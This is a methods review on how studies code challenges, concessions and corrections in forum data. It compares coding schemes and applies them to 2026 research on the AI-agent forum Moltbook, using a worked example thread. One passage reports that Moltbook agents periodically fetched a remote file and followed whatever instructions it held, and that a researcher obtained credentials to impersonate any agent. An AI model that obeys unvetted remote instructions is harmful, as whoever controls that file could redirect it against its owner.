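# Coding Challenge, Concession and Correction Automatically in Large Conversation Corpora

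## Discourse acts and what it takes to count them

In the study of conversation, coding means labeling each message according to written rules. A label can record the message's discourse act, which is what the message does in the conversation, such as challenging or conceding, as distinct from its topic. Researchers used to code small sets of transcripts by hand. Programs now code millions of forum messages, and in 2026 several research groups used them to find out whether AI agents (language models that post and reply with some autonomy) dispute and correct one another as people do. Much of that work concerns Moltbook, a forum for such agents. The studies report rates, such as the number of challenges per hundred replies or concessions per hundred challenges. These rates can differ between two groups because the groups behave differently or because the acts were counted differently.

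A small invented thread illustrates how much room there is for the second. Ana writes on a neighbourhood forum (message 1) that the number 14 bus has run ten minutes late every morning since the Mill Road bike lane opened in March, so the lane should go. Ben replies to her post (message 2): "Isn't that when they dug up the bridge?" Ana answers him (message 3): "Fair point, the bridge explains some of it. The lane still costs us five minutes." Chloe, also replying to the opening post, writes only that the lane opened in April (message 4). Ben replies to Ana's answer (message 5): "The operator's log has the delays starting in February." Ana's last message (message 6) is at the end of the thread and is not posted as a reply to any comment: "April, right. And if it was late in February, it isn't the lane. I take that back."

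A challenge is a reply that contests an earlier message's truth, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. On a generous reading, the thread has three challenges (messages 2, 4 and 5), but a coder who requires a phrase such as "I disagree" or "that's wrong" will find none. Message 2 is a question, and Ben may only want information. Message 4 contests a date, so it is both a challenge and a correction, and the coder has to choose between them if the rules allow only one label per message. Message 5 contains no word of disagreement.

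Corrections, which replace or amend a claim thought to be wrong, are no easier to count. Chloe makes one, but Ana also cuts her ten minutes to five in message 3 and adopts Chloe's date in message 6. Ben's February log undercuts his own remark about the bridge, though he doesn't mention this.

Even the concessions take judgment to code, though they look safest because Ana writes "fair point" and "I take that back". Message 3 is a partial concession, in which she grants one point but keeps her claim. Message 6 is a full concession if her claim was that the lane delays the bus, but not if it was that the lane should go, because she never gave that up. The concession rate also depends on whether we count messages or participants. Two of the six messages contain a concession, while one of the three participants conceded anything. Because message 6 wasn't posted as a reply to any comment, a program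 that follows reply links will record Ben's message 5 as unanswered.

### Where the notions come from

The idea of classifying what people do with words goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin distinguished uttering a sentence from the act a speaker performs in uttering it (promising, warning, objecting) and from its effect on the hearer. His rough inventory of verbs puts "concede", "withdraw", "object to" and "correct" in one family, the expositives, which show how an utterance fits into an argument. John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), added conditions for each kind of act. Someone who asserts a thing should have evidence for it and believe it, and commits to its being true. Challenges can be sorted by which of these they target, since "source?" questions the evidence and "that's false" disputes the truth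 of what the speaker has committed to. Searle's later work on indirect speech acts covers Ben's message 2, which is a question in form but serves as an objection. A program that only matches words lacks the context hearers use to recognize the objection.

The concept of repair comes from a different line of research. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks studied how people in recorded talk deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. They distinguished who points out the trouble from who fixes it. A listener who asks "you mean Tuesday?" initiates repair, and the original speaker then usually carries it out. Outright correction by someone else, which is what Chloe did, was much less common in their recordings. Repair is a sequence, so anyone counting it needs to look at more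 than one message.

Forum researchers use "repair" more broadly. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, cite the 1977 paper but define repair as an attempt to resolve the issue a challenge raised, whether by clarification, self-correction, apology with adjustment or supporting evidence. Including supporting evidence departs from the older sense, because a person who answers "source?" with a source has defended the claim, and there may have been nothing to repair. The broader definition makes sense for forums, where most trouble is disagreement, but a repair rate based on it counts people who back down together with people who stand firm.

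The third line of work comes from logic. Charles Hamblin, in *Fallacies* (1970), treated a dialogue as a game in which each player has a commitment store, a public list of statements the player must answer for, whether or not they privately believe them. Asserting something adds it to the list. If an opponent asks "why?", the player must give grounds for the statement or withdraw it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguished assertions, which a player must defend if challenged, from concessions, which the other side may use as premises but the player need not defend.

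In these terms, message 3 adds a commitment to Ana's store (the bridge explains some of the delay) and message 6 removes one (the lane causes it). Both count as conceding in everyday English. The store is probably the clearest basis for telling partial from full concession, and it also shows why a coder has to settle what the claim was before labelling anything. It handles silence badly, because Hamblin's players have to answer, while a forum poster can leave without defending or conceding the claim, and the store then stays unchanged.

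### From concept to number

A published percentage for an act such as concession depends on several choices. Researchers define the act, choose a unit (a sentence, a message or a whole thread), and choose a coder, which may be a person, a list of cue words, a trained classifier or a language model. The coder assigns labels, and researchers divide the label counts by a chosen denominator to get a rate, which they can compare with other rates.

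Zhang and colleagues counted challenges in a Moltbook philosophy community. Their unit was the nested comment, which replies to another comment instead of to the opening post. They detected challenges with a list of cues such as "source?", "that's wrong", "what do you mean" and "disagree". The list flagged 171 of 1,520 nested comments (11%) as challenges. Two of the 171 (1.2%) drew a reply from anybody, and none drew a detected repair. The reply rate is 0.13% if the denominator is all nested comments instead of challenges.

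These rules detect no challenges and no repairs in Ana's thread, which most readers would call a good example of public correction. Messages 2, 4 and 6 are dropped before coding because they don't reply to a comment. Message 5 does, but it contains none of those four phrases. "Fair point" is on the list of repair cues, but a repair must belong to an episode (a challenge together with the message it answers and the replies that follow), and there is no episode without a detected challenge above it. Zhang and colleagues chose cues for precision and describe the result as a screening protocol, not a full count of challenges.

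Changing the denominator can shift a rate just as much, even when every label stays the same. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) sampled 1,500 random Moltbook posts and found gossip in 37, or 2.5%. But 57.3% of the sample were machine-generated posts for minting crypto tokens. Excluding those leaves 640 posts, and the same 37 are 5.8% of them.

Coder errors are a separate issue, and describing them requires some terms. Suppose a coder labels 1,000 replies and we know which ones really are challenges.

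| | Really a challenge | Really not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a challenge | 60 true positives | 20 false positives | 80 |
| Not labelled | 40 false negatives | 880 true negatives | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that contain the act, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of labelled messages that contain the act, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of messages containing the act that the coder labels, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of messages without the act that the coder leaves unlabelled, here 880 of 900, or 97.8%. The measured rate is 8%, close to the true 10% only because the 20 false alarms offset half of the 40 misses. With 40 false alarms, the measured rate would have been exactly right even though 80 messages were coded wrongly.

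If the same coder, with the same recall and specificity, labels a forum where only 10 replies in 1,000 are challenges, it catches 6 of them and mislabels about 22 of the other 990 as challenges. Precision falls to 21%, and the measured rate of 2.8% is nearly three times the true rate of 1%. A coder's precision on one forum therefore can't be assumed to hold on another where the act is rarer or more common.

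Researchers have to fill in the "really" columns with human judgements. Humans disagree about cases like Ben's question, so studies also report agreement statistics such as kappa.

### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its layout follows Reddit's, with topic communities (submolts) that hold posts and threaded comments. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source personal assistant, which stays on in the background of its owner's computer and carries out tasks.

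Two days after Moltbook launched, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) described how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file. The agent follows the instructions to sign up and sends back a claim link, and the owner then posts on X to prove ownership. The file also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks. In the version Willison copied, an agent that had not checked Moltbook for four hours or more was to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow whatever instructions it contained.

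That second file, a checklist for looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting, drives much of what happens on the site. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) recovered 41 archived snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes in the platform's first weeks. On 5 February the interval between checks went from four hours to 30 minutes. On 8 February the platform capped new agents' first-day activity, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. A redesign of the heartbeat around 1 March came just before a 48% drop in posts. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, so the size of any one effect is doubtful, though the drop after the first-day caps is hard to attribute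 to anything else.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* after inspecting how the OpenClaw software assembles an agent's input. They concluded that identity files, behavioural instructions and the contents of the context window (the text the model has before it when it writes) largely determine the output. This matters a good deal when counting challenges and replies, because the coded rate is the same whether an agent that never answers a challenge read it and moved on or had no step in its checklist that would bring the challenge into its context window.

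It is also uncertain who is posting. In early February, Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Later that month, Moltbook added a puzzle for posters to keep humans out. *Form Without Function* offers strong evidence of automation among the heaviest users, including one account with 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. That looks more like a script than a language model reading a thread and answering it, so "agent" in these datasets covers more than one kind of poster.

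Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and took its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running, but activity is well below its early peak. For *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. Activity peaked in the second week and then declined; comments settled at a steady level while posts kept falling. The number of agents depends on how they are counted. In June the site's own counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents, some 207,000 of them verified by a human owner. Di Ciocco and colleagues found 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July, but only the 45,507 that had written a comment could have challenged anyone in a reply.

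One reason to compare Moltbook with a human forum is that a rate for agents alone is hard to interpret. If 11% of nested comments in a community are challenges, we need a comparison to tell whether that is high or low. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts make claims about identity, has no human comparison and describes this as its most important gap in external validity. The comparison is practical because Moltbook borrowed its layout from human forums, so the same program can process posts, comments and reply links from both. The two are also similar enough to make their differences interesting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity on Moltbook is as unevenly spread as in human communities and that attention to posts fades in a similar way, but that upvotes grow with the size of a discussion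 in a way that human upvotes do not. Zhang and colleagues also have a practical motive, which is that where agents work among other agents, correction has to come from peers, and a false claim can persist if nobody takes up the objections to it.

Studies that compare Moltbook with a human forum differ in which forum and period they use. Zhang and colleagues use Reddit, which shares Moltbook's structure and main language, and restrict their main analyses to comments from 2018 to 2021 to exclude text written by language models. Di Ciocco and colleagues use Reddit data from the first half of 2008, when Reddit had just let users create communities, so that both platforms are at a similar age. Hua and colleagues avoid Reddit because Moltbook copies it, and they argue that a similarity between the two might come from the shared template rather than the speakers. They use PTT, one of Taiwan's largest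 bulletin boards, which is public and threaded like Moltbook but grew from a different design. The drawback is that their baseline is in Mandarin and covers twenty years of posts, while their Moltbook data covers seven weeks.

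## Coding schemes for challenge, concession and correction

Coders need one set of written rules for both sides of the comparison, whichever human forum serves as the baseline. Researchers have written such rules since the 1990s for phone calls, television debates, classrooms, Wikipedia and Reddit. Hardly any of these schemes have separate labels for challenge, concession and correction, and a few use one of these terms to mean something else.

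### General dialogue-act schemes

James Allen and Mark Core drafted DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers) in 1997 for conversations in which two people plan a task. Coders label each utterance in several layers, including one for what it sets up, such as a question or a request, and one for how it responds to something earlier. The labels for responding to a proposal or claim are accept, accept-part, maybe, reject-part, reject and hold. Hold is for replies that leave the matter open, for example by asking about it. Accept-part and reject-part suit a partial concession well. DAMSL also has a label for a listener correcting a speaker's slip, but none for withdrawing an earlier claim.

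Coders applied an adapted version with 42 labels to 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers (the Switchboard corpus) and reached a kappa of 0.80, which is high for this kind of work. But about 5% of the utterances were agreements and only about 0.2% were rejections. Most were statements or short acknowledgements like "uh-huh", so coders could reach 0.80 while disagreeing about nearly every rejection.

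DAMSL is still in use. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split AI agents' messages into functional units and label them with DAMSL. The agents were fitting hidden mathematical functions and could post on a shared board, so their messages were closer to the planning talk DAMSL was made for than to forum arguments.

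The international standard ISO 24617-2, first published in 2012, defines dialogue acts by what the sender assumes and what the sender wants the addressee to know. In a disagreement, the sender tells the addressee that something the addressee takes to be true is false. In a correction, the sender also supplies a replacement. Chloe's message in the bus thread ("the lane opened in April") counts as a correction because she has reason to think that Ana believes it was March. The standard has no label for conceding, and its self-correction label covers only fixing one's own wording while speaking, so Ana's "I take that back", several messages later, would be coded as agreement. Annotator agreement is reported separately for each corpus coded with the standard and varies by dimension.

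### Inference Anchoring Theory

Katarzyna Budzynska and Chris Reed's Inference Anchoring Theory comes from the study of argument and is closer to Hamblin's dialogue games. Analysts mark what each speaker said, the propositions involved, and the act that connects the two. They attach many of these acts, including challenging and disagreeing, to the step from one utterance to the next, so they can't assign these acts to a reply without looking at the message it answers.

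Challenging here means only asking for the grounds of a claim, as in "why do you think so?" A speaker who puts forward something incompatible with the claim is disagreeing, so Ben's message about the operator's log would be a disagreement. Questions and challenges are each divided into pure ones, which seek an answer, assertive ones, which also convey the speaker's opinion, and rhetorical ones, which don't seek an answer.

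The label "popular conceding" marks a statement that a speaker presents as common knowledge needing no defence. This is close to Walton and Krabbe's sense of a concession as a premise nobody has to defend, but the label is easy to misread as backing down. An analyst would probably code Ana's "fair point" as agreeing rather than popular conceding.

Two large corpora use the theory. US2016 covers television debates from the 2016 American presidential campaign and Reddit comments on them, and QT30 covers thirty episodes of the BBC's *Question Time*. Agreement between analysts is around 0.6 in both, on kappa or a closely related measure. Those figures cover whole analyses, including how analysts linked premises to conclusions, so they don't measure how reliably people identify challenges.

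### Schemes made for online discussion

Amy Zhang, Bryan Culbertson and Praveen Paritosh published the Coarse Discourse labels for Reddit in 2017. Annotators give each comment one main act: question, answer, announcement, agreement, appreciation, disagreement, negative reaction, elaboration or humor. They also mark which earlier comment it responds to. Disagreement includes correcting, criticizing and contradicting, so challenge and correction share a label. Concession has no separate label and is counted as agreement. Three annotators labelled each thread. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two coders, was about 0.65.

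*How to disagree well* (De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) codes 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors on articles' talk pages, 3,865 utterances in all. Its coding scheme is based on the essayist Paul Graham's hierarchy of disagreement, which runs from name-calling at the bottom to refuting the central point at the top. The scheme's nine rebuttal tactics keep that order, but its eight coordination tactics, such as asking questions and suggesting a compromise, are unordered. An utterance can receive up to three rebuttal labels and two coordination labels.

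The label "conceding / recanting" requires an explicit admission that one is willing to give up one's point. Announcing that one is leaving the discussion has a separate label, "bailing out", which at least keeps it from being counted as a concession. There is no label for correction. A factual correction would usually be a refutation, while correcting spelling counts as "policing the discussion", three levels lower.

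In three pilot rounds, a professional annotator and one of the researchers coded the same utterances, discussed the differences and expanded the definitions. Kappa was 0.17 in the first round, 0.50 in the second and 0.55 in the third. These figures come from 194 utterances, and there is no separate figure for conceding. Some of the early disagreement was over the phrase "central point", which could mean the root of the whole dispute or the essence of the message being answered. De Kock and colleagues chose the second meaning, so the central point can change as the discussion goes on. The professional annotator then coded the main corpus alone.

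*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), a study of editors' discussions on Wikipedia's sister database, Wikidata, separates reasoned challenges from bare opposition. In 21 controversial threads, 33% of posts made a challenge by counterexample and 14% made one by proposing an alternative. Another 8% only registered disagreement, mostly as a vote. Whether these posts count as challenges depends on the definition, and they will be more common in forums where people vote in the comments.

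The most detailed of these schemes has 31 tags. Zakharov, Hadar and colleagues (2021), in *Discourse Parsing of Contentious, Non-Convergent Online Discussions*, developed it on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They wanted to judge discussions by how responsive people are to one another, since many good discussions never end in agreement. A reasoned disagreement is a CounterArgument, and further tags describe how the writer delivers it:

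- AgreeBut is for partial agreement within a disagreement.
- Softening is for saying something nice before or after disagreeing.
- CriticalQuestion is for a counterargument phrased as a question.
- DirectNo is for a flat "this is simply not true".

The scheme codes full agreement with the previous speaker as Convergence and groups it with the low-responsiveness moves. Annotators label the central response of a whole post, using only the posts before it as context.

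Two annotators coded each discussion and agreed in 95% of instances, but agreement that high can arise by chance when a tag is rare. AgreeBut applies to about 2.4% of posts. If two people each put that tag on a random 2.4% of posts, they would agree on 95% of all posts, nearly always because neither had used it. Zakharov and colleagues also held a consolidation session after each discussion and kept only the labels on which both annotators agreed. This makes the training data cleaner but removes many of the borderline posts that a new coder will have to code.

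### Classrooms and moderated debates

Education researchers care about challenge because students may learn from having to defend an idea. The teachers' version of the Scheme for Educational Dialogue Analysis, developed by Sara Hennessy and colleagues, has a challenge code for questioning or disagreeing with an idea. Other classroom schemes have no such code. In *Annotating Student Talk in Text-based Classroom Discussions*, Lugini, Litman and colleagues (2019) label each move in an argument as a claim, evidence or a warrant (the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim). Two pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.73 on 250 moves that had already been divided up. Contradicting a classmate and opening a new topic both count as claims, so the labels can't be used to calculate how often students challenge each other.

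In the moderation scheme *WHoW* (Chen, Frermann and Lau, 2024), "confronting" means that a moderator prompts one speaker to respond to another without contesting anything, so the label is less useful here than it sounds. Krippendorff's alpha for the six dialogue acts was 0.49 on television debates and 0.59 on radio panels, even though the annotators had a flowchart.

### Two definitions from 2026

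Zhang and colleagues define challenges broadly, counting requests for justification, direct disagreement and calling someone out for breaking a norm. Their definition combines challenging and disagreeing, which Inference Anchoring Theory separates, and includes the policing of tone and rules, which de Kock and colleagues place near the bottom of their hierarchy.

Their definition of repair is also broad, and it has several versions. In the main one, a repair must be the challenged author's direct reply to the challenge. A looser version accepts a repair-like response within the next few comments or within a fixed time. When Zhang and colleagues later asked two language models to code repair, they widened the definition again to include "substantive engagement with the critique" and acknowledging a shift of topic. Under that wording, even an author who argues back without evidence may count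 as repairing. Readers therefore need to check which definition each repair rate in this study uses.

Human annotators agreed on 95% of labels when they checked the cue lists against 265 items. On the widest definition of repair, the two language models had a kappa of 0.77 on Moltbook and 0.44 on Reddit. One human annotator misread the task and judged whether each challenge was substantive, instead of whether a repair followed it. This annotator's agreement with the others was close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the labels. Ten items shared between annotators were enough to reveal the problem.

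Hua and colleagues studied how people and agents respond to gossip, and they define a challenge by its effect on the whole thread. Coders first record the opening post's evaluation, for instance that a certain colleague is lazy. They then label each reply by its "net push", the direction in which it moves the thread's consensus about that evaluation. Alignments push toward the evaluation, challenges push against it, neutral additions push neither way, and solicitations press for more details. Coders also label the original poster's replies, but the analysis excludes them.

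The same message can get opposite labels under the two definitions. Suppose a post calls a colleague lazy, one reply defends him, and a second reply tells the defender she is wrong. Zhang and colleagues would label the second reply a challenge because it contests an earlier message. Hua and colleagues would label it an alignment because it supports the opening post. In a long argument between two camps, challenges include attacks from both sides under the first definition, but only attacks on the poster's side under the second.

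Net push also doesn't capture concession. The analysis leaves out posters who back down, and it counts a critic who comes round to the poster's view as aligned, the same as someone who agreed all along. On a test set of 80 replies, two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.55 when distinguishing alignment from challenge. The language model that did the main coding had a kappa of 0.64 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other. Hua and colleagues selected these replies to balance the labels, so the figures can't be compared directly with agreement on an ordinary sample.

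### Boundary cases

Questions are hard to code in every scheme because they can express disagreement as well as ask for information. De Kock and colleagues exclude rhetorical questions from "asking questions" and treat them as disagreement. Zakharov and colleagues have separate tags for requesting clarification, attacking an argument's validity ("can I see the evidence?") and making a counterargument in the form of a question. On ChangeMyView, 11.8% of posts contained a counterargument in question form and 3.5% a request for clarification, so a coder who treated every question there as a request for clarification would be wrong more often than right. On a support forum, requests for clarification might well be more common than counterarguments. Zhang and colleagues list "What do you mean?" as a challenge cue, although it would often be a plain request for clarification.

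Coders have to decide whether the "yes" in a "yes, but" reply concedes anything. AgreeBut applies when the writer accepts part of the other person's argument, and Softening when the writer is only being polite. Zakharov and colleagues' example of Softening is "that's a good point, but...". Zhang and colleagues list "good point" as a repair cue, so the same phrase can count as a disagreement strategy in one study and a repair in another. Under the net push rule, the coder ignores the compliment and judges which way the reply pushes overall.

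Thanks raise a similar problem, because "thanks for the correction" signals acceptance and "thanks for sharing" does not. The Coarse Discourse labels separate appreciation from agreement by whether the comment evaluates the merits of the other person's points. Zhang and colleagues' full repair list includes "thanks for" and "i agree", but the stricter version they use as a check omits both. A codebook could also require the writer to identify the point being granted, which would exclude most courtesies but miss a terse concession such as "ok, true".

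When coding corrections, coders need to distinguish pointing out a mistake from fixing it, as Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks do. When Ana writes "April, right", she is adopting Chloe's correction, but a single label would record her message as either a self-correction or an agreement. De Kock and colleagues' "conceding / recanting" label covers both people who yield to an opponent and people who notice their own mistake. A study of whether a community corrects its members should separate the two cases. Under the direct-reply definition of repair, a bystander's correct answer doesn't count as repair, even though the thread now contains it.

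Hua and colleagues tell coders to classify a joke by what it does in context, so mockery of the same target counts as alignment. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the coder's judgment. In one of their threads from PTT, the Taiwanese bulletin board, people are condemning a maternity-clinic group for insurance fraud when someone remarks that it is a fine company, since it helps the birth rate. Hua and colleagues read this as a reply that reopens the question. It could also be a deadpan joke mocking the company, which would make it an alignment. Zakharov and colleagues avoid part of the problem by tagging sarcasm as tone, separately from the move, but their coders still have to decide what the move is.

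The last case is disagreement with a person instead of a claim. The Coarse Discourse scheme labels attacking or mocking a commenter as a negative reaction, not disagreement. Under net push, attacking the original poster is a challenge. De Kock and colleagues' level 1 covers both attacks on a person's credibility and dismissals like "that is ridiculous", and the annotator used it 575 times. This label appeared with a counterargument (119 times) more often than it appeared alone, so excluding personal attacks altogether would lose real arguments. Coders need to be able to give such a message both labels.

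### One thread under three schemes

The table applies three of these schemes to the bus thread, and some of its labels are debatable. The six messages are coded as one sequence, and for net push, Ana's complaint about the bike lane counts as the opening evaluation. Strictly, Hua and colleagues would exclude the thread because nobody in it is gossiping about a person.

| Message | de Kock and colleagues | Zakharov and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
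|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana: the lane delays the bus and should go | Contextualisation | Opening post | Opening evaluation |
| 2. Ben: isn't that when they dug up the bridge? | Counterargument | CounterArgument, CriticalQuestion | Challenge |
| 3. Ana: fair point, but the lane still costs five minutes | Repeated argument | CounterArgument, AgreeBut | Left out (original poster) |
| 4. Chloe: the lane opened in April | Refutation | NoReasonDisagreement | Neutral addition |
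| 5. Ben: the log has delays from February | Refutation | CounterArgument, Sources | Challenge |
| 6. Ana: April, right; I take that back | Conceding / recanting | Convergence | Left out (original poster) |
| **Challenges** | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Concessions** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Concessions per challenge** | 33% | 50% | 0% |

Much of the difference comes from message 3. Ana keeps her claim, so the message isn't a concession under de Kock and colleagues' scheme, which requires her to relinquish her point. Under Zakharov and colleagues' tags, the same message is both a counterargument and a partial agreement, so it adds one to the challenge count and one to the concession count. Message 4 is a challenge only if disputing a date counts as disputing the claim. Chloe doesn't say whether the lane should stay, so under net push her message counts as adding a fact.

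None of the three schemes has a correction label, so the thread's corrections are not marked as such in any column. Coarse Discourse would label messages 4 and 5 as disagreements and message 6 as an agreement. Messages 2 and 3 could be labeled in more than one way, because each comment gets only one main act.

### Fine or coarse, function or form

The published figures don't show that fewer labels lead to better agreement. Lugini and colleagues reached 0.73 with three labels and the Switchboard coders reached 0.80 with 42, while Chen and colleagues, who had cut their dialogue acts from eight to six after a pilot, got 0.49 on debates. The material and the statistics differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the schemes, but they do suggest that agreement depends more on what a coder has to infer than on the number of labels. For example, an "uh-huh" is easy to recognize however many other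 labels there are.

Merging labels helps when the labels that coders confuse end up in the same group. De Kock and colleagues trained a model to predict the tactics in their scheme, and it never correctly identified either kind of refutation in 44 test cases, often choosing "counterargument" instead. That confusion is harmless in a study that only needs a challenge rate, because refutations and counterarguments are all challenges. Confusing a softened disagreement with a partial concession still causes errors after merging, because a challenge is counted as a concession or the reverse.

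Fine labels can be merged after coding, but splitting a coarse label requires going back to the messages. In *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024) prompted GPT-4 to assign the Wikipedia tactics and reported "stating your stance" and "repeated argument" as one feature. Most fine labels are rare, however. In a thousand ChangeMyView posts we would expect about 24 with AgreeBut, too few to say much about whether two groups differ. A practical compromise is to use fine labels for the distinctions that matter here, between politeness, partial concession and full concession, and coarse labels elsewhere.

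Coding by surface form can be repeated exactly, because the coder only checks whether a phrase is in the message. Researchers usually want to know a message's function, but that depends on context, and studies differ in how much context they give the coder. Zakharov and colleagues' annotators use only earlier posts. Hua and colleagues' coder receives the thread (up to 15 replies on PTT), so a later reply can affect how it codes an earlier one.

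Functional definitions also differ in how easily they apply to agents. ISO 24617-2 defines disagreement by what the sender assumes to be true, but it is disputed whether a language model assumes anything. Net push and Hamblin's commitment stores depend only on the public conversation, so a coder can apply them to both agents and people without settling that question.

Surface form is most misleading when the two groups being compared differ in how politely they disagree. Two forums might each have 100 disagreeing replies in which nobody gives up any part of a claim, but 40 replies on one forum and 10 on the other begin with "good point, but". A coder who counts that phrase as a concession would find concession rates of 40% and 10%, while a coder who requires people to give up part of a claim would find zero on both.

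## Units, reply links and denominators

Two research groups could use the same codebook and coder and still publish different rates. Before labeling begins, they might choose different ways to split the conversation into units, different amounts of it to show the coder, or different totals to divide by.

### Units and context

Message 3 in the bus thread has two sentences. "Fair point, the bridge explains some of it" concedes something, and "The lane still costs us five minutes" reasserts the claim. A coder who labels sentences can label each one separately, but a coder who labels messages has to decide how to label the combination. The unit also changes the concession rate. Two of the thread's six messages contain a concession (33%), but only two of its nine sentences do (22%), counting Ana's opening post as one sentence. A group that writes longer messages will therefore tend to have a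 lower rate per sentence, even if its members concede in the same share of messages.

A drawback of coding sentences is that reply links connect whole messages, so they don't show which sentence a reply answers. In *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture*, Morio and Fujita (2018) had annotators label 5,559 sentences from a civic forum in Nagoya as claims, premises or neither. In a second pass, the annotators linked claims to the sentence they answered in the parent post. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.55 for the sentence labels and 0.43 for these links, so identifying what a sentence responded to was at least as hard as labelling it.

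Many studies instead use the reply pair, a message together with the one it answers. *STEntConv* (2024) uses a dataset of 42,894 such pairs from Reddit, each labelled as agreement, disagreement or neutral. Pairs work for coding challenges but are too short for coding repair, so Zhang and colleagues use episodes.

The text that gets a label can be shorter than the text the coder reads. *Cortex* (2026), a resource on content-analysis software, calls these the recording unit and the context unit. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), a study of groups of students and AI agents, coders labelled single utterances but also read the three before and the three after. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) cautions, however, that extraneous material can mislead both human and machine coders. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify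 Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), a language model agreed best with human coders when given a moving window of messages and the thread each belonged to.

Showing raters the context of a comment can change how often they call comments toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes 10,000 news comments that raters first judged alone and new raters then judged with the parent comment in view. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports that raters called 7.2% of the replies in this set toxic without the parent and 1.2% with it. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), the toxic share of Wikipedia talk page comments instead rose from 0.6% to 1.5% with context, but the two groups of raters judged different comments.

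Context could also raise or lower a challenge rate. Chloe's "the lane opened in April" looks like a plain statement of fact until the coder sees that Ana wrote March, which makes it a challenge. "That's wrong" looks like a challenge on its own, but the speaker may be agreeing that some third person is wrong.

### Rebuilding reply links

Forum datasets often store comments as a list, so a program has to reconstruct the conversations. In the Moltbook format described by Dube and colleagues, each comment has an identifier and a parent field. The parent field holds the identifier of the comment being answered, or is empty if the comment answers the post directly. The program attaches each comment to its parent and counts depth from the post, so direct replies have depth 1 and replies to those have depth 2.

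Ana's last message has an empty parent field, so the program treats it as a reply to her own opening post.

Missing data causes other errors. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, checked an archive of Moltbook's first week and found that every parent identifier pointed to an existing comment and that no reply was older than its parent. But the archive contained no comments from a 41.7-hour period in which it recorded 38,166 new posts. A challenge made shortly before such a gap can look unanswered even if someone answered it during the gap. In this case, leaving out comments from the 24 hours before the gap did not change the results.

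Researchers also need rules for threads with missing posts and for posts with no replies. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) discards posts whose parent is missing but keeps deleted comments as empty nodes, since somebody took part at that point. *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"* (2022), a study of political discussion on Twitter, drops tweets that received no reply. That is reasonable for studying discussions, but it would raise the rate in a study of how often posts draw a challenge, because unanswered posts would be missing from the denominator.

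Some forums don't record which post a reply answers. *Thread Reconstruction in Conversational Data using Neural Coherence Models* (2017) found that assuming every post answers the previous one, or that every post answers the first, worked fairly well. Hua and colleagues note that PTT also keeps replies in a flat log. They can still code net push, which depends only on the opening evaluation, but calculating how often challenged commenters return would require first guessing who challenged whom.

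### Forums where most comments answer the post

Moltbook has reply links, but few comments reply to another comment. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that 93.4% of 11.25 million comments reply directly to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of 519,297 threads with comments. Nesting is more common in larger threads. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no nesting, although the reply chains stayed short.

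Zhang and colleagues look for challenges only in nested comments, which make up an average of 66.3% of comments in their Reddit communities but 6.4% in the matched Moltbook communities. Their data therefore omit any challenge that an agent makes directly under a post, where most Moltbook comments go. The 171 challenges they found in the Moltbook philosophy community are 0.8% of its 22,009 comments, but that isn't the community's challenge rate, because they never searched the 20,489 direct replies to posts.

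Including direct replies could change the challenge rate a great deal, but it would probably not reveal many more repairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of Moltbook's post authors never comment in their own threads, so few can have answered a challenge there.

### How long to wait for an answer

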